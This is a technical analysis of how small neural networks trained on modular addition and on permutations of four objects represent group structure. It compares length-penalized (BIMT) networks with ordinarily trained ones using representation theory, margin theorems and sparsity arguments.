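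Recent theory suggests that cosets aren't inevitable. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied similar networks with a squared activation in place of the ReLU, trained on all pairs and without weight decay. For any finite group, they proved that from almost every random start, an idealized version of the early training drives each neuron to a single irrep (or an irrep and its complex conjugate). For the irreps of permutation groups, the neuron's three lists take the form

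l(a) = s·ρ(a)v,  r(b) = v·ρ(b)t,  u(c) = s·ρ(c)t,

up to scale. Apart from signs, this is the form that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks, with one difference. Nothing in the theorem requires s and t to belong to a small ρ-set. They can point in any direction, and for most directions the lists aren't constant on any cosets.

In a wide network of this kind, the random start has no preferred direction, so s, t and v should point in all directions equally often and independently. Squaring l(a) + r(b) gives a product term 2·l(a)·r(b) and two terms that each depend on only one input. When these are multiplied by u(c) and averaged over all neurons, the single-input terms cancel and the product term becomes a positive multiple of χ(abc⁻¹). These are the scores that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, so their algorithm may describe networks with a squared activation well, even though ReLU networks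 do something more specific. The cosets in ReLU networks would then have to come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the ReLU itself or weight decay. Training the same network with each combination of activation and weight decay would show which is responsible.

Which irreps a network favors also depends on the set-up. In the S₄ networks of He and colleagues, higher-dimensional irreps took up more neurons because random initialization gives them a larger share of the weights. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reports that networks with a squared activation learn irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group elements.

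## What did length-penalized training find on permutations of four objects, and does it match?

Liu and colleagues report more about the embedding for permutations than for addition, but less about the rest of the network. They describe patterns in all the active embedding neurons, but they don't discuss individual hidden neurons or report any knockouts. They present the result as support for Chughtai and colleagues' account, in which networks multiply representation matrices. The embedding does fit representation theory, but not in the way they suggest.

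### The experiment

The network has the same design as the addition network, with a single embedding table for both inputs. Liu and colleagues also kept the same training recipe, so the network presumably trained on 80% of the 576 pairs, or about 461, leaving 115 for testing. In the journal version, they report 100% accuracy over five random seeds, whether they trained with BIMT, plain L1 or no penalty.

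The average modularity score was 0.129 with no penalty, 0.371 with plain L1 and 0.634 with BIMT, the highest for any of the eight tasks in the paper. The length penalty and neuron swaps together raised the score by 0.263 over plain L1, compared with 0.100 for modular addition.

Only nine of the 32 embedding neurons stayed active. Neuron 22 gives the sign of the permutation. Each of the other eight is close to +1, −1 or 0 on every permutation, once its values are scaled so that the largest is 1. Liu and colleagues say these eight correspond to subgroups or cosets.

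### Why nine is not a match

In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that the nine active neurons agree exactly with representation theory, because S₄ has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries. But one of the nine neurons is the sign neuron, and the sign belongs to a different one of S₄'s five irreps:

| Irrep | Dimension | Matrix entries | What the matrices do | Faithful |
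|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | Leave everything unchanged | No |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | Multiply by +1 or −1 | No |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 4 | Rotate and reflect a triangle | No |
| Tetrahedron (the standard irrep) | 3 | 9 | Rotate and reflect a tetrahedron | Yes |
| Cube | 3 | 9 | Rotate a cube | Yes |

(The triangle's corners stand for the three ways of splitting four objects into two pairs.)

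Each matrix entry is a function on the group, a list of 24 numbers, one for each permutation. Entries of different irreps are orthogonal, so multiplying two such lists term by term and adding the products gives zero. Wu and colleagues use this fact to assign neurons to irreps. The entries of a single irrep are also independent, so none of the nine entries of a 3 × 3 irrep is a combination of the other eight.

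Nine neurons can hold at most nine independent functions. The sign takes up one, which leaves eight, and a complete 3 × 3 matrix needs nine. The embedding therefore can't carry out the first step of Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm in full for either three-dimensional irrep. Later layers could in principle fill in the missing entries, since two rows of a rotation matrix determine the third.

This assumes that the other 23 neurons contribute nothing. Liu and colleagues draw every weight in their diagrams and note that the diagrams look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible, so some neurons that look inactive could still have a small effect.

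A ρ-set circuit would need fewer functions. For a, it uses only the three coordinates of ρ(a)v, where v is the vector its neurons share, and for b, it uses the three coordinates of v·ρ(b). The two sets have one function in common, v·ρ(g)v, so a shared embedding table needs five functions for each three-dimensional irrep, or six with the sign. The minimum is therefore six neurons on this account and ten on the other. The observed nine matches neither, but it doesn't rule out the ρ-set account, because an L1 penalty can favour several sparse neurons over a few dense ones.

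The network needs at least part of a three-dimensional irrep. Each function in the three smaller irreps takes the same value on the identity as on the permutation that swaps objects 1 and 2 and swaps 3 and 4. With only those irreps, the network would give these two permutations the same embedding and could not answer every question correctly.

### What the residual proves

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the nine neurons hold a 3 × 3 matrix. They took the tetrahedron irrep ρ and looked for the linear map V that best turns its nine entries into the nine neurons' values. If E(g) is the list of those values for permutation g, the error is

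L = Σ_g |E(g) − V·vec(ρ(g))|² / Σ_g |E(g)|²,

where vec writes the matrix as a list of nine numbers. L is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 if the irrep explains nothing. The best fit had L = 0.56. They concluded that the embedding is not a linear transformation of the faithful representation and that "at least some extent of non-linearity is at play".

The first half of this conclusion is right if "the faithful representation" means the tetrahedron irrep, but the second half doesn't follow. The irreps of S₄ have 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 24 entries in total, all independent, and a function on the group is a list of 24 numbers. So any embedding, even a random one, is a linear combination of irrep entries, and a poor fit to one irrep shows only that the embedding uses others.

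Orthogonality also gives the number an exact meaning. The total squared size of the embedding splits into five shares, one for each irrep, and L is the sum of the four shares outside the tetrahedron irrep. The network thus had 44% of its squared size in the tetrahedron irrep and 56% in the others. Some examples show how little the 0.56 says about departures from representation theory:

- A network that used only the cube irrep would have L = 1, the worst possible value, although its embedding would be a faithful representation.
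- A network with the sign neuron and the complete tetrahedron matrix could have L = 0.25. This assumes that the matrix has its sparsest form, described below, and that all the nonzero values are equal in size.
- A random embedding would have L = 0.625 on average, because 15 of the 24 dimensions lie outside the tetrahedron irrep. With nine neurons and normally distributed values, about one random embedding in 12 would fit as well as the real one.

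The values near +1, −1 and 0 show that the real embedding is far from random, but the fit alone hardly does.

Liu and colleagues got the same minimum from 100 random starting points, but this adds no evidence about the network, because the fit reduces to an ordinary least-squares problem, which has only one minimum value. Their formula also includes a change of basis for ρ, but that change is linear, so V can absorb it.

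A better test would calculate all five shares for each neuron. If f is a neuron's list of 24 values, the part of f in an irrep with dimension d and character χ is

f_χ(g) = (d/24) Σ_h χ(h) f(hg).

The squared sizes of the five parts add up to the squared size of f. In most ordinarily trained networks, a hidden neuron's input has nearly all of its squared size in one irrep. This calculation would show whether the same is true of the nine embedding neurons.

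### A sparser representation than the paper considered

Liu and colleagues suspected that sparsity explains the poor fit. They measured sparsity by effective dimension, D = 2^S. Here S is the entropy, in bits, of the absolute values of all 9 × 24 = 216 numbers in the embedding, scaled to add up to 1. If n of the numbers are equal in size and the rest are zero, D is n.

The learned embedding had D ≈ 80, compared with about 120, 108 and 153 for the tetrahedron irrep written in three different bases. The researchers concluded that probably no single faithful representation is as sparse as the learned embedding, and conjectured that the network combines several representations to make its embedding sparser.

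A single faithful representation can be sparser, and the rotations of a cube are a standard example. They form the group S₄, because each rotation permutes the cube's four long diagonals and every permutation of the diagonals comes from exactly one rotation. Groupprops' *Octahedral group is isomorphic to S4* contrasts this with the tetrahedron, for which only the even permutations are rotations.

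Place the coordinate axes through the centres of the cube's faces. Every rotation then sends each axis to an axis, possibly reversed, so its matrix has one nonzero entry in each row and column, either +1 or −1. A quarter turn about the vertical axis, for example, has the matrix

[ 0  −1  0 ; 1  0  0 ; 0  0  1 ].

The bottom-right entry is +1 for the four of the 24 rotations that leave the vertical axis as it is (turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°). It is −1 for the four that turn the axis upside down, and 0 for the 16 that send it to a horizontal axis. The first four form a subgroup, and the second four are one of its cosets. Each of the other eight entries is also +1 for four rotations, −1 for four and 0 for 16, and each set of four is a coset.

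Each matrix has three nonzero entries, so the 24 matrices have 72 in total, all of equal magnitude. The effective dimension is therefore 72, lower than the learned embedding's 80.

One of the paper's own bases confirms that the scale is the same as in the paper. In that basis, the corners of the tetrahedron are (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1). The six permutations that leave the last corner in place have matrices with three nonzero entries. The other 18 send one of the first three corners to (1, 1, 1), which fills a whole column, so their matrices have five nonzero entries. Every nonzero entry is +1 or −1, and 6 × 3 + 18 × 5 = 108, the value Liu and colleagues report.

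The tetrahedron irrep can also reach an effective dimension of 72. Multiplying each cube matrix by the sign of its permutation gives the tetrahedron irrep and keeps every zero entry at zero. In this basis, the axes pass through the midpoints of the tetrahedron's opposite edges. The basis with an effective dimension of 153 describes the same regular tetrahedron with one corner pointing straight up, so rotating the axes is enough to reduce 153 to 72.

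The other part of the conjecture, that the network combines several representations, is probably right. Such a combination also explains the residual of 0.56 without any nonlinearity. Combining irreps can make a neuron sparser. For example, the average of a cube entry and the matching tetrahedron entry equals the cube entry on even permutations and zero on odd ones, so it is nonzero on four permutations instead of eight.

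A preference for sparsity can't fully explain what the network learned, though, because the sign neuron is nonzero on all 24 permutations. Networks trained without the length penalty on S₅ also typically learned the sign irrep, so its presence here doesn't need an explanation specific to that penalty.

### Which neurons belong to which irrep?

Values of +1, −1 and 0 don't by themselves identify an irrep. A neuron that is +1 on four permutations, −1 on four and 0 on 16 can belong to any of the three larger irreps. S₄ has three kinds of four-element subgroup, and each goes with a different irrep:

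| A subgroup on which a neuron could be +1 | Irrep |
|---|---|
| The identity, a cycle of four objects, its square and its inverse | Cube |
| The identity, two swaps with no object in common, and both swaps together | Tetrahedron |
| The identity and the three permutations that swap two pairs | Two-dimensional |

In each case, the −1 values must fall on a suitable coset of the same subgroup. If they fall on a different coset, the neuron can mix irreps.

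Liu and colleagues marked the neurons' values on a Cayley graph, a diagram with a dot for each permutation and arrows showing the effect of applying chosen permutations. Red arrows represent a cycle of four objects, and blue arrows a cycle of three. The two cycles combine into a single swap, so the graph is the skeleton of a rhombicuboctahedron, a solid made of squares and triangles. MathWorld lists this graph as having 24 nodes and 48 edges. When the solid is viewed through one of its red squares, the dots form four rings, which are an inner square of four dots, two octagons of eight each, and an outer square of four.

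Neuron 14 is +1 on the inside square and −1 on the outside one, and Liu and colleagues note that red arrows never lead out of its active set. Each square is therefore a coset of the subgroup generated by a cycle of four. In the four-ring layout, the squares are also opposite faces of the solid, so neuron 14 is exactly an entry of the cube matrix. Whatever the layout, a neuron that is constant on these cosets can't contain any of the tetrahedron irrep, because a cycle of four objects fixes only the zero vector in that irrep. An entry of the tetrahedron matrix would alternate between +1 and −1 around each square, because every red arrow switches a permutation between even and odd.

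Neuron 15 is +1 on the inside octagon and −1 on the outside one. In the same layout, it is the sum of the other two entries in the same row of the cube matrix (or the same column, depending on the order in which the arrows compose permutations). In terms of the cube, both neurons depend only on which face a rotation brings to the top:

| Face brought to the top | Neuron 14 | Neuron 15 |
|---|---|---|
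| The top face itself | +1 | 0 |
| The bottom face | −1 | 0 |
| Either of two neighbouring side faces | 0 | +1 |
| Either of the other two side faces | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 15 is +1 on eight permutations that form two cosets of four permutations each, rather than a single coset, so describing every neuron as a subgroup or coset is slightly too simple.

Neurons 14 and 15 fit each of the rival descriptions of ordinarily trained networks. They are combinations of irrep matrix entries, they are constant on cosets, and they are projections of a ρ-set, in this case the six directions from the cube's centre to its faces.

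The remaining six neurons are harder to assign to irreps. Moving the values of neuron 8 along the blue arrows gives neuron 10, and neurons 11, 12, 13 and 16 look alike up to translations and rotations of the graph. A neuron in the two-dimensional irrep could behave like neuron 8. The subgroup in the last row of the table of subgroups has three cosets among the even permutations, and the blue arrows carry each coset to the next. If neuron 8 were +1, −1 and 0 on these cosets, neuron 10 would have the same values shifted by one coset. But entries of the cube and tetrahedron matrices can be related in the same way, because moving a function around the group never takes it out of its irrep. For the same reason, neurons 8 and 10 must contain the same mixture of irreps, and the other four must share a mixture if their resemblance is exact, so identifying one neuron from each set would then identify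 all six.

The residual narrows this down. The sign neuron contains none of the tetrahedron irrep, and on this reading neither do neurons 14 and 15, so that irrep's 44% share must come from the other six neurons. The embedding would then contain at least three irreps: sign, cube and tetrahedron.

A rough count is consistent with this reading. The three identified neurons have 24 + 8 + 16 = 48 nonzero values. If all the nonzero values in the embedding were equal in size, an effective dimension of 80 would leave 32 nonzero values for the other six neurons, so the tetrahedron irrep's share could be at most 40%. The measured share is close, at 44%, and differences in size between neurons could explain the gap.

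These identifications all come from the paper's descriptions of its figures, and nobody seems to have measured the irreps in the embedding. KindXiaoming provides a notebook for the permutation task as well as one for addition. Measuring the irreps requires only nine lists of 24 numbers, although a new training run might learn a different mixture of them.

### How far does the circuit match ordinary ones?

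The closest comparison is with the 100 ordinary networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S₄, also on 80% of the pairs. Each of these had separate embedding tables for a and b and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, whereas the length-penalized network has two hidden layers. Its first hidden layer can apply different weights to a and b, but it has to build both inputs from the same nine functions.

The answers match, since the length-penalized networks were 100% accurate. The logits could match or not. There are 24³ = 13,824 of them, and Liu and colleagues compare none with the published formulas. The accounts of ordinary networks make predictions that are easy to test:

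- If the network treats every question alike, the score of c depends only on g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, and the 13,824 scores reduce to 24 numbers.
- If the scores are also sums of characters, as in the matrix account, they reduce further to five numbers, one for each type of permutation that g can be. The six possible swaps must then all get the same score.
- A single ρ-set circuit built on the four corners of the tetrahedron can't give all six swaps the same score. It penalizes a swap by the distance between two of four numbers on a line, and four different numbers can't all be equally far apart. Several such circuits added together could come closer to equal scores.

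The features partly match. Sign neurons and coset patterns both occur in ordinary networks, and on the reading above, the length-penalized network has both. But Wu and colleagues found their regularities in the inputs to hidden neurons, which are weighted sums of the embedding. A hidden neuron that sums several of the nine embedding neurons could mix irreps even if each of the nine is pure, or be pure even if they are mixed. A fair comparison would use the 24 inputs that each first-layer neuron receives from a and the 24 it receives from b.

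The choice of irreps may also differ. On S₅, ordinary networks most often learned the irreps with the smallest ρ-sets. On S₄, the tetrahedron irrep's smallest ρ-set has four vectors, so a complete circuit takes 16 neurons, while the cube irrep's has six, so a complete circuit takes 36. The S₅ pattern suggests that the tetrahedron would be more common. Finding a clear cube neuron is therefore mildly surprising, but one length-penalized network is too few to establish a preference.

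The results don't show how the network combines a with b. Embedding values of −1, 0 and 1 would make literal matrix multiplication easier than in ordinary networks, because Chughtai and colleagues' recipe multiplies such values exactly with four ReLUs. Multiplying two complete 3 × 3 matrices this way takes 27 products, or 108 ReLUs. But the embedding can't hold a complete matrix alongside the sign, and every extra neuron adds to the L1 penalty. Both facts favour a smaller circuit, perhaps one like the ρ-set circuit, which needs only part of each matrix.

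The second hidden layer makes other algorithms possible. For example, the first layer could compute which coset contains ab, and the second could combine several such results before the network scores the answers. Recording each hidden neuron's activity on all 576 pairs would reveal more about the algorithm than knockouts would. A neuron that computes an entry of ρ(ab) has the same value for all 24 pairs with the same product, whereas the activity of a first-layer neuron in the ρ-set circuit usually varies among those pairs, and only the sum over many neurons depends on the product alone.

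## Can a change in training pressure change the algorithm a network learns?

No published measurements show directly whether BIMT changes the algorithm, but researchers have varied the training of similar networks in many other ways. The effects fall into three groups. A change of coordinates puts the same features in different neurons. A change of features alters which frequencies or irreps the network uses, how many it uses, or how pure they are. A change in the combining step alters how the network combines features of a with features of b. By the standard set out earlier, a network with new coordinates or different frequencies still uses the same algorithm, but one with a new combining step does not.

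### A penalty for which theory gives a full answer

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* covers networks with one hidden layer, a squared activation and no learned embedding. It identifies which of these networks have the largest margin. A network's margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, on the input where this difference is smallest, after scaling all networks' weights to the same overall size. When training loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the margin of the network that minimizes the loss approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty gets weaker.

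Everything depends on how one measures size. If ωᵢ lists all the weights into and out of neuron i, the theorem uses the L₂,₃ norm,

‖θ‖ = (Σᵢ ‖ωᵢ‖₂³)^(1/3),

which is the measure based on cubed lengths mentioned earlier. The result, one frequency per neuron and every frequency somewhere in the network, holds for networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 232 for p = 59.

The reason for single frequencies is short. Let u, v and w be a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answers, and let hats mark their Fourier transforms. The neuron's average contribution to the lead is proportional to

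Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j).

A frequency that holds a share e of a neuron's squared size can contribute at most an amount proportional to e^(3/2). One frequency with the whole share can contribute up to 1 unit, while four frequencies with a quarter each can contribute up to 4 × 1/8, or half a unit. The network as a whole uses all the frequencies because this prevents any wrong answer from scoring close to the right one. With all 29 at equal strength for p = 59, the right answer scores 29 and each wrong answer scores −0.5.

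In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. The activation becomes xᵏ, the norm becomes L₂,ₖ₊₁ (which adds up the lengths raised to the power k + 1), and the required width becomes 2^(2k−2)(p − 1). They trained a network of 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. The neurons settled on single frequencies and together covered all 23.

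A similar theorem holds for permutations of three, four or five objects. Each neuron uses one irrep, and the network uses every irrep except the trivial one. The ordinarily trained S₅ networks described earlier mostly used two irreps. The norm may not be the cause of this difference, since those networks had 128 ReLU neurons, while the theorem requires 1,190 neurons with a squared activation.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to L1

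The link between weak penalties and large margins holds for any norm, including L1, but the later steps of the proof fail for L1. Those steps use Plancherel's theorem to find the best neuron. By this theorem, a list and its Fourier transform have the same sum of squared magnitudes, up to a constant. The sum of absolute values, which L1 measures, is not preserved in this way. For example, a pure wave has about 59 nonzero entries but only one frequency, and a list with one nonzero entry contains all the frequencies equally.

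An appendix to the same paper describes a lookup network that makes this concrete. It has two neurons for each pair (a, b), and each neuron has one nonzero weight for a, one for b and one for the answer. For p = 59, one can compare its margin with that of the theorem's 232-neuron Fourier network:

| How one measures size | Network with the larger margin |
|---|---|
| Length of each neuron's list, cubed and added (L₂,₃) | Fourier, by a factor of 5.5 |
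| Absolute sum of each neuron's list, cubed and added | Lookup, by a factor of 60 |
| Absolute sum of all weights (plain L1) | Fourier, by a factor of 15 |

Plain L1 penalizes the absolute values of the weights, which favours few nonzero weights within each neuron and few neurons overall. The lookup network needs 6,962 neurons, so plain L1 doesn't favour it, but some third kind of network might have a lower penalty than both networks compared here.

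### How many frequencies each penalty favours

A rough calculation shows how the penalty affects the number of frequencies. Suppose a ReLU network gives each frequency its own circuit and divides a fixed weight budget equally among F of them. Under weight decay, the weights in each circuit shrink by a factor of √F, and under L1 by a factor of F. The signal shrinks by that factor once for every layer of weights that it passes through. Multiplying the result by the leads calculated earlier for p = 59 gives these margins, relative to a network with all 29 frequencies:

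| Frequencies | Weight decay, two layers of weights | Weight decay, three layers | L1, two layers | L1, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 4.7 |
| 17 and 44 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 2.4 | 35 |
| 3, 17 and 44 | 0.35 | 1.08 | 3.4 | 33 |
| All 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight decay columns match the behavior of trained networks. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (for p = 71) and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (for p = 97), ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no learned embedding and weight decay spread their neurons almost evenly over all the frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer gives the network a third layer of weights, and the preference for all the frequencies disappears. This may explain why McCracken and colleagues observed a sharp drop in the number of frequencies, which they couldn't account for.

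L1 pushes much harder towards a few frequencies. The length-penalized addition network has at least three layers of weights under the penalty, so two or three frequencies would be unsurprising. But weight decay also favors a few frequencies in networks that deep, so finding a small number would be weak evidence that the length penalty had done anything unusual.

### Training pressures that change the features

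Sager and colleagues trained networks with different learning rules. A learning rule here includes both the method that assigns each neuron its learning signal and the optimizer that turns those signals into weight changes. One was deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's output towards the target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. They then kept only the strongest input frequencies and counted how many each network needed to recover 95% of its test accuracy. For p = 31, which has 15 frequencies, networks needed an average of 6.7 after ordinary backpropagation with the Adam optimizer and 9.3 after deep feedback control.

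They also rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally strong signal. The effective number of neurons in that layer rose from 154 to 254 out of 256, and the computation again spread over more frequencies. With only the six strongest frequencies left, accuracy was 69%, compared with 86% for the ordinary network.

Neither change seems to have altered the combining step, since none of the rules that led to grokking produced the Pizza algorithm. The logits of networks trained with different rules correlated at 0.43 to 0.47, about the same as the 0.45 between two networks that differed only in their starting weights. The evidence is incomplete, because a sum of waves in a + b − c explained only 57% of the variance in the ordinary network's logits and 42% with equalized signals. However, when fitted on the training pairs alone, that sum still classified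 every held-out pair correctly, so the unexplained part isn't needed for the right answers.

The number of frequencies can change far more than this. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 97. They penalized hidden activity h whose length strayed from √d, where d is the number of neurons in the layer:

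penalty = (‖h‖ − √d)² / d.

The penalized network formed a cluster of about ten neurons for each of the 48 frequencies. The same kind of network, trained with strong weight decay but without this penalty, concentrated on two or three frequencies. Both reached 100% accuracy, but the penalized network generalized after 2,460 passes through the data instead of 15,540.

This is the clearest case here of a penalty changing a network's features without changing its answers. Tiwari and colleagues call their evidence about the cause correlational, because the penalty altered several properties of the network at once. They also scored each neuron by its correlation with waves in a alone, which can't show how the neuron combines a with b.

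### The shape of the waves

A neuron's features can change while its frequency stays the same. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, ReLU networks learned input weights close to square waves, with intermediate values only where the sign changes. Among neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase still equalled the sum of the two input phases almost exactly (circular correlation 0.9986).

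The activation function seems to determine which input wave shape works best. In hand-built ReLU networks with 128 neurons, square waves gave 79.7% accuracy and cosines gave 74.8%. With a squared activation, square waves gave 98.6% and cosines gave 99.97%. A square wave has about 81% of its squared size in its main frequency and 9% in the frequency three times as high, so a neuron with square-wave inputs would look impure in a Fourier spectrum even though it follows the usual phase rule.

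That rule also persisted when 30% of the training labels were corrupted. Validation accuracy fell to 0.40%, but replacing each neuron's weights with clean waves of the same frequency and phase raised it to 95.8%.

An L1 penalty should push the shape in a different direction. Consider waves that all contain a cosine of amplitude 1 at the main frequency. Their average costs per weight are:

| Shape | Mean squared size | Mean absolute size |
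|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Square wave | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Narrow spikes at the peaks and troughs | Much larger | About 0.50 |

Weight decay favours the cosine, while an L1 penalty favours spikes. A length-penalized network might therefore have narrower peaks and more zeros than an ordinary one, and so more frequencies in each neuron. The prediction loss also affects the shape, for example by favouring square waves under ReLU, and its effect could outweigh the difference between the penalties.

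A neuron can also fail to settle on any frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves this for a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay. From some starting weights, the neuron stops responding to any input. From others, it keeps responding strongly to one pair (a, b) and memorizes that pair's answer. In the simplest cases, its weights end up spread equally over all frequencies, so for p = 59 each frequency has 1/29 of their squared size. Both outcomes have a positive probability under random starting weights, but the proof doesn't give those probabilities.

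This shows that gradient descent alone doesn't force neurons into pure frequencies, but it isn't an alternative algorithm for a whole network, because a single neuron can't solve the task. In networks that do learn frequencies, the starting weights partly determine which ones survive. Memana summarizes the theory from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* as a competition in which initial strength and phase alignment matter.

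### What has changed the combining step?

A change of architecture is the strongest candidate for changing the algorithm a network learns. As Zhong and colleagues raised the attention rate, the share of ordinary attention, networks moved sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour. When distance irrelevance was low, gradient symmetricity was almost always close to 1, so the two measures agreed on which networks were Pizzas.

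The attention rate determines whether the network can multiply features through attention at all, so it isn't a training pressure in the sense that a penalty is. A penalty leaves the available operations the same and changes only which solutions have a low loss. Placing the embeddings side by side instead of adding them is also a change of architecture, since it changes how a network combines its inputs. Fourier features persist under even larger changes. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in networks that read their inputs one after another.

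A penalty could make the combining step look different without changing its nonlinear operation. If the penalty shrank the companion circles in a Pizza network, the logits would depend more on a − b. This effect should matter less in the length-penalized network, which doesn't need companion circles.

### Direct tests of sparsity

The network that Notsawo and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry before its first ReLU layer. Because the architecture already computes the product that the Clock algorithm uses, we can't tell from this experiment whether L1 would lead a network to combine a and b differently.

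L1 can also fail to produce a general solution. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* offers a reason. After a network has memorized its training examples, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, until rounding errors prevent further learning. Weight decay pulls harder as the weights grow, but L1 pulls with constant strength and may be too weak to stop this growth, particularly in deep networks and transformers. This could explain why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking with L1. The length-penalized networks did generalize, so this failure doesn't apply to them.

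Pruning gives more information about the circuits. Sager and colleagues removed first-layer neurons one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose loss did the least harm, until test accuracy fell below 95%. They included networks in which each neuron had a trainable multiplier that weight decay could shrink, which works as a sparsity penalty on whole neurons. For a first layer of 2,048 neurons, the averages were:

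| Training | Neurons left | Variance in logits explained by waves in a + b − c, before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73 | 66% | 55% |
| Equalized learning signals | 171 | 90% | 81% |
| Shrinking multipliers | 18 | 75% | 75% |

The sparsest circuit was about a quarter the size of the ordinary one and fitted the Fourier formula at least as well. This is the best evidence that strong sparsity can leave the Fourier computation in place. The experiment doesn't test BIMT, because the multipliers remove whole neurons instead of penalizing each connection separately. Like the earlier fits to the Clock formula, this fit can't rule out the Pizza algorithm.

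According to the same work, a neuron stays in use when its learning signal is large compared with the pull of the penalty. Adjusting weight decay separately for each neuron, without changing the gradients, spread the circuit as widely as equalizing the signals did. An L1 penalty in the loss should have a similar but more severe effect, because its pull doesn't weaken as a weight shrinks.

Sparsity can also mean that only some of a network's neurons are active for each token. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers in which a router sends each token to one of four groups of neurons. On modular addition, all five networks with a learned router generalized, usually within about 10,000 passes. Four of the five with a fixed random router generalized, after about 25,000 to 40,000 passes. On a related addition task, the choice of router had no detectable effect on how the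 networks divided the work between attention and the other layers.

### What this predicts for a length penalty

| Part of the circuit | Likely effect of a length penalty | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Features line up with single neurons | Strong, from the cost calculation and the rings in the trained network |
| Number of frequencies | A few, as in ordinary deep networks or slightly fewer | Moderate, from the margin calculation and the weight decay results |
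| Shape of the waves | Narrower peaks, with extra frequencies | Weak, from the cost calculation alone |
| Combining step | The same as in an ordinary network with the same layout | Moderate, since the penalties and learning rules tested have not clearly changed it |

The prediction for the combining step matters most for the overall comparison, but it rests on a lack of counterexamples. Several of the experiments didn't measure that step, and none measured it under L1. The earlier duplicate-neuron calculation is also evidence against the prediction, because a penalty on every extra neuron favours operations that need few neurons. The most likely outcome is that the length-penalized addition network computes roughly the same function of a and b as the ordinary network, with fewer neurons and larger errors.

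The margin calculations describe a network that has reached the best possible solution in the limit of a very weak penalty. No theorem covers the middle phase of BIMT's schedule, when the length penalty may be strong enough to remove parts of a circuit that modestly improve the predictions.

For a prime modulus, all frequencies are algebraically equivalent, so plain L1 doesn't favour any of them, but a length penalty can because it also depends on the order of the answers in their row. Swaps can arrange the 59 answers so that the runs of one frequency k sit side by side. The runs of 2k and 3k would then form only two or three blocks, while those of an unrelated frequency would scatter. The length penalty would therefore favour frequencies that are small multiples of each other. The prediction loss would push strongly against that choice, because k, 2k and 3k at equal strength give the correct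 answer a lead of only 0.08 over the runner-up, compared with 1.06 for 3, 17 and 44.

The prediction is less reliable for permutations. Sager and colleagues found that equalized signals also spread the computation over more neurons on S₅, but they checked the algorithm only for addition. An L1 penalty should favour the tetrahedron irrep of S₄, because its complete circuit needs fewer neurons than the cube's, yet the length-penalized network appears to contain cube neurons. Either the network uses only part of the cube circuit, or the number of neurons a circuit needs doesn't reliably predict which circuit the penalty selects.

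## How much easier to understand are the length-penalized circuits?

A circuit can be easy to understand because it has few active parts, because a reader can find those parts by eye, or because it has a short, correct explanation. BIMT clearly reduces the number of active parts and makes them easier to see. There is much less evidence that it shortens the correct explanation, and most of that evidence comes from tasks other than the two algebra problems.

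### What the modularity scores measure

Here are the average modularity scores that Liu and colleagues reported for the two tasks, side by side:

| Training | Modular addition | Permutations of four objects |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.129 ± 0.012 |
| Plain L1 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.371 ± 0.031 |
| BIMT | 0.535 ± 0.027 | 0.634 ± 0.043 |

Newman's modularity compares the connection weight inside groups of neurons with the weight expected by chance. It doesn't measure understanding because it depends only on the wiring. For example, shuffling the labels on the 59 answers would make nearly every answer wrong but leave the score unchanged.

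Moving neurons around in the drawing doesn't change the score either. It measures whether groups exist, not whether a reader could spot them.

The score also tends to rise with sparsity. Plain L1 ignores position, yet it produces 71% of the total increase on modular addition and 48% on permutations. A chain of 101 neurons, each connected only to the next, is an extreme case. It has no natural parts, but cutting it into ten pieces gives a modularity of 0.81, higher than any average in the paper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that further studies need to separate the effects of sparsity and modularity.

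A network's weights can become more modular without its computation becoming more modular. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning had this effect on a vision transformer, a network that processes images.

### What a reader can see at once

The best argument for BIMT is that readers don't have to search for the neurons that matter. In the permutation network, they can see that nine of the 32 embedding neurons are active. That leaves 216 numbers to explain, each close to +1, −1 or 0 after scaling, compared with 768 in an ordinary embedding of the same size.

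The rings in the addition network are also visible without principal component analysis, which earlier researchers used to find them. If an embedding contains two rings of equal size, principal component analysis can return arbitrary mixtures of them, which obscures both. This can't happen when each ring has its own pair of neurons. Such a ring can be described by its frequency, radius and starting angle, while a ring in an arbitrary plane would also require two lists of 32 numbers to specify the plane.

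BIMT gives its clearest results on some of the paper's other tasks. One network had to compute two formulas, one using only the inputs x₂ and x₄ and the other only x₁ and x₃. BIMT split it into two separate halves, so a drawing of the network shows that the formulas are independent. Another network, which separated two crescents of points, ended up with six useful hidden neurons, and its whole computation can be written as one formula with 13 fitted numbers.

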